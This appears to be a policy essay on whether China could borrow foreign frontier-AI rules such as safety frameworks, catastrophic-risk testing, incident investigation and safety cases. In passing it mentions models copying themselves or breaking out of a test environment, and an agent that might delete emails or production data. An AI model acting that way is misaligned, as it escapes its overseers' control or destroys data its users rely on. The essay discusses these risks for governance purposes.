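1. The company already submits documents on its training data, the people or firms that labelled the data, and its plans for monitoring the service. It would add a safety framework, with several thresholds above the model's current abilities and the precautions it would take at each.
2. The company already tests the model for 31 risks, mainly to do with content, discrimination, business conduct, individual rights and reliability. It would add tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps using the Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing set.
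3. The regulator would approve the filing only if the company had adopted a framework and the model had passed the tests.

China's regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or set thresholds and precautions themselves. The second option would suit China's existing system better, because its standards already specify pass marks for content.

The proposal also has a Chinese precedent. In a February 2024 draft of the standard that now contains the 31 risks, TC260 told developers to pay close attention to long-term dangers, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 had therefore thought about testing for such dangers more than a year before it issued the 2025 standard, which includes none of them among its 31 categories.

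The argument is most convincing about administrative capacity. Yao says nearly 800 models had completed filing by May 2026, and no American state has comparable experience approving AI models before release. A regulator that can make companies test their models' answers to thousands of political questions could also make them test whether a model helps people build weapons, although it would need different experts to judge the results.

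The filing system would still miss some risks, because the generative AI rule exempts research and internal use. Brookings warned in 2023 that the exemption might leave the CAC unable to see how companies develop their models. A model can break out of a test environment or help with a cyberattack before its developer applies to release it. Illinois requires companies' frameworks to cover the risks of using frontier models internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. China would need a new rule, or at least a change to the exemption, to do the same.

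### Would the foreign tools work in China?

The paper accepts that safety frameworks work only for dangers that developers can foresee and measure. It also raises concerns that companies may hide bad results and that government control may make the rules too rigid. These are good reasons to start with rules that are easy to revise, which would suit the rapid, targeted approach to AI that Zhang Linghan describes in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). TC260 could change a threshold in a technical standard much more easily than the NPC could amend a law.

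Political aims are a bigger obstacle. The CAC built its tests to control information, whereas much of the Western system depends on making information public. When a Californian company publishes its safety framework, journalists, researchers and employees can notice if the company breaks a promise. A Chinese company would more likely give its framework to officials and publish little. The regulator might learn as much or more, but nobody outside could tell whether the regulator had overlooked a problem.

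Chinese scholars are more open to some of these ideas than current practice suggests. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes how the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law would protect employees who report safety concerns. A company that retaliated would owe at least twelve months' wages. The protection covers more kinds of concern than the EU Act's, which covers only breaches of the Act. But this is still a scholars' proposal, and a government that wants to control news of AI accidents could easily leave the protection out.

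Industry could also weaken a rule borrowed from abroad. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, says that some influential Chinese technology companies have successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies. The companies would have a strong argument against mandatory tests for catastrophic risks, because the tests could delay models that compete with American ones.

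Part of the Western toolkit does not work for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, block users or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem. They expect China to see pressure to restrict such models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

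China also has commercial reasons to resist restricting open weights. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that DeepSeek, now partly state-owned, intends to keep releasing its weights, and that Chinese developers increasingly rely on revenue from abroad. American federal policy offers no model for such restrictions, since the Trump administration encourages open weights.

But open weights also make testing before release more important. If China adopted only the tests and the power to delay a release, it would get the parts of the foreign system that its developers most need. It is unclear whether China would use them against a national champion.

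The missing template is a more serious problem for AI agents. ChinaFile says Western statutes barely cover systems that act on their own for a user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says China's binding rules don't yet cover agents. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft would require providers to let users withdraw an agent's permissions and stop its work.

Chinese officials had to improvise when OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through companies and local governments in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators, worried about data security, moved to restrict it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national cyber emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. An industry alliance then told organisations to monitor their agents and shut down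 any that behaved abnormally. These measures were sensible, but they addressed one product after it was already widely used.

### Lessons from reactors, aircraft and medicines

If foreign AI law is too new to serve as a model, regulators could borrow from the rules for other dangerous technologies. Nuclear power and aviation use "safety cases", in which a company must present evidence that its system is safe enough for a particular use. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a company can pass a standard list of tests without considering dangers the list leaves out. Researchers have already proposed safety cases for frontier AI.

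Aviation also offers a way to learn from accidents. Investigators look for causes without assigning blame, so pilots and engineers have less reason to hide mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend similar investigations after AI incidents. Such investigations may be difficult in China, where officials and companies can expect punishment for an embarrassing failure, but the country's aviation regulator already works with the idea of investigating without blame.

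China has borrowed foreign standards in aviation. Its airworthiness standards for large passenger aircraft are called Part 25, like the American ones, and have much the same content. A Chinese AI regulator could therefore learn about safety engineering from Chinese aviation regulators, who have applied foreign methods for decades.

Drug regulation is the closest precedent for approving AI models before release. A company tests a medicine on small groups, then larger ones, and the regulator decides whether the benefits justify the risks for a particular illness. AI developers could likewise release a model to a few trusted users first and widen access as evidence accumulates. They already run studies comparing what people can do with and without a model, much as drug trials compare patients who do and don't receive a medicine.

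Aviation, pharmaceutical and nuclear regulation can't supply a threshold for AI. Aircraft engineers can estimate how often a part will fail from long experience with similar parts, and drug companies can count side effects, but AI has no comparable history of catastrophes from which to calculate risk. Anyone can also copy an open-weight model, so regulators can't locate every copy as they can locate nuclear reactors. The regulation of these older technologies is most useful as a guide to who must prove what, and to whom.

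China's filing system already lets officials delay a release, a power that most foreign rules for frontier AI don't provide. Officials could use foreign frameworks to identify which dangers to test for, and safety cases to make companies defend their answers. A Chinese regime could combine all three without a complete foreign template for any of them.

### Which rules would China copy?

The prediction that China would copy American frontier rules is hard to assess, because the United States has state laws and voluntary federal programmes but no federal statute. The state laws may not last in their present form. Yao notes that the White House's March 2026 legislative framework would override state AI rules, though generally only Congress can do that. If Congress did, China could end up copying a state law that no longer had force, which would be a worse problem than the mismatch Yao sees in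 the spread of the GDPR.

The EU is a safer source because its duties apply across a large market and carry substantial fines. Its code of practice also describes the tool in more detail than the American statutes do. But delays to other parts of the AI Act have made copying the EU closely harder to defend.

China would probably copy individual parts, through a TC260 standard linked to filing. The framework document, the capability tests and the deadlines for reporting incidents would be the easiest to adopt. A numerical trigger would also be easy, because the export controls that China proposed in October 2026 already use 10²⁶ calculations as one test of an advanced model. Illinois's audits may be less foreign than they seem, because China already requires audits of how companies handle personal data. Public disclosure and whistleblower protection would be much harder to adopt.

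None of this makes China likely to copy foreign rules soon. Those rules are mature enough to borrow from, so their newness alone can't explain why China hasn't done so. The cost to Chinese AI companies and the priority China gives to controlling content are better explanations. A serious accident or a clear instruction from the Party leadership could prompt China to copy them sooner than another year of enforcement in California would.

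If China issued such a standard, a general requirement to test for biological weapons would be weak evidence of borrowing, because Zhang and colleagues themselves say other jurisdictions are independently reaching conclusions similar to China's. A requirement that every framework include a tier no current model has reached would be much stronger evidence, because the EU's code has the same unusual feature.
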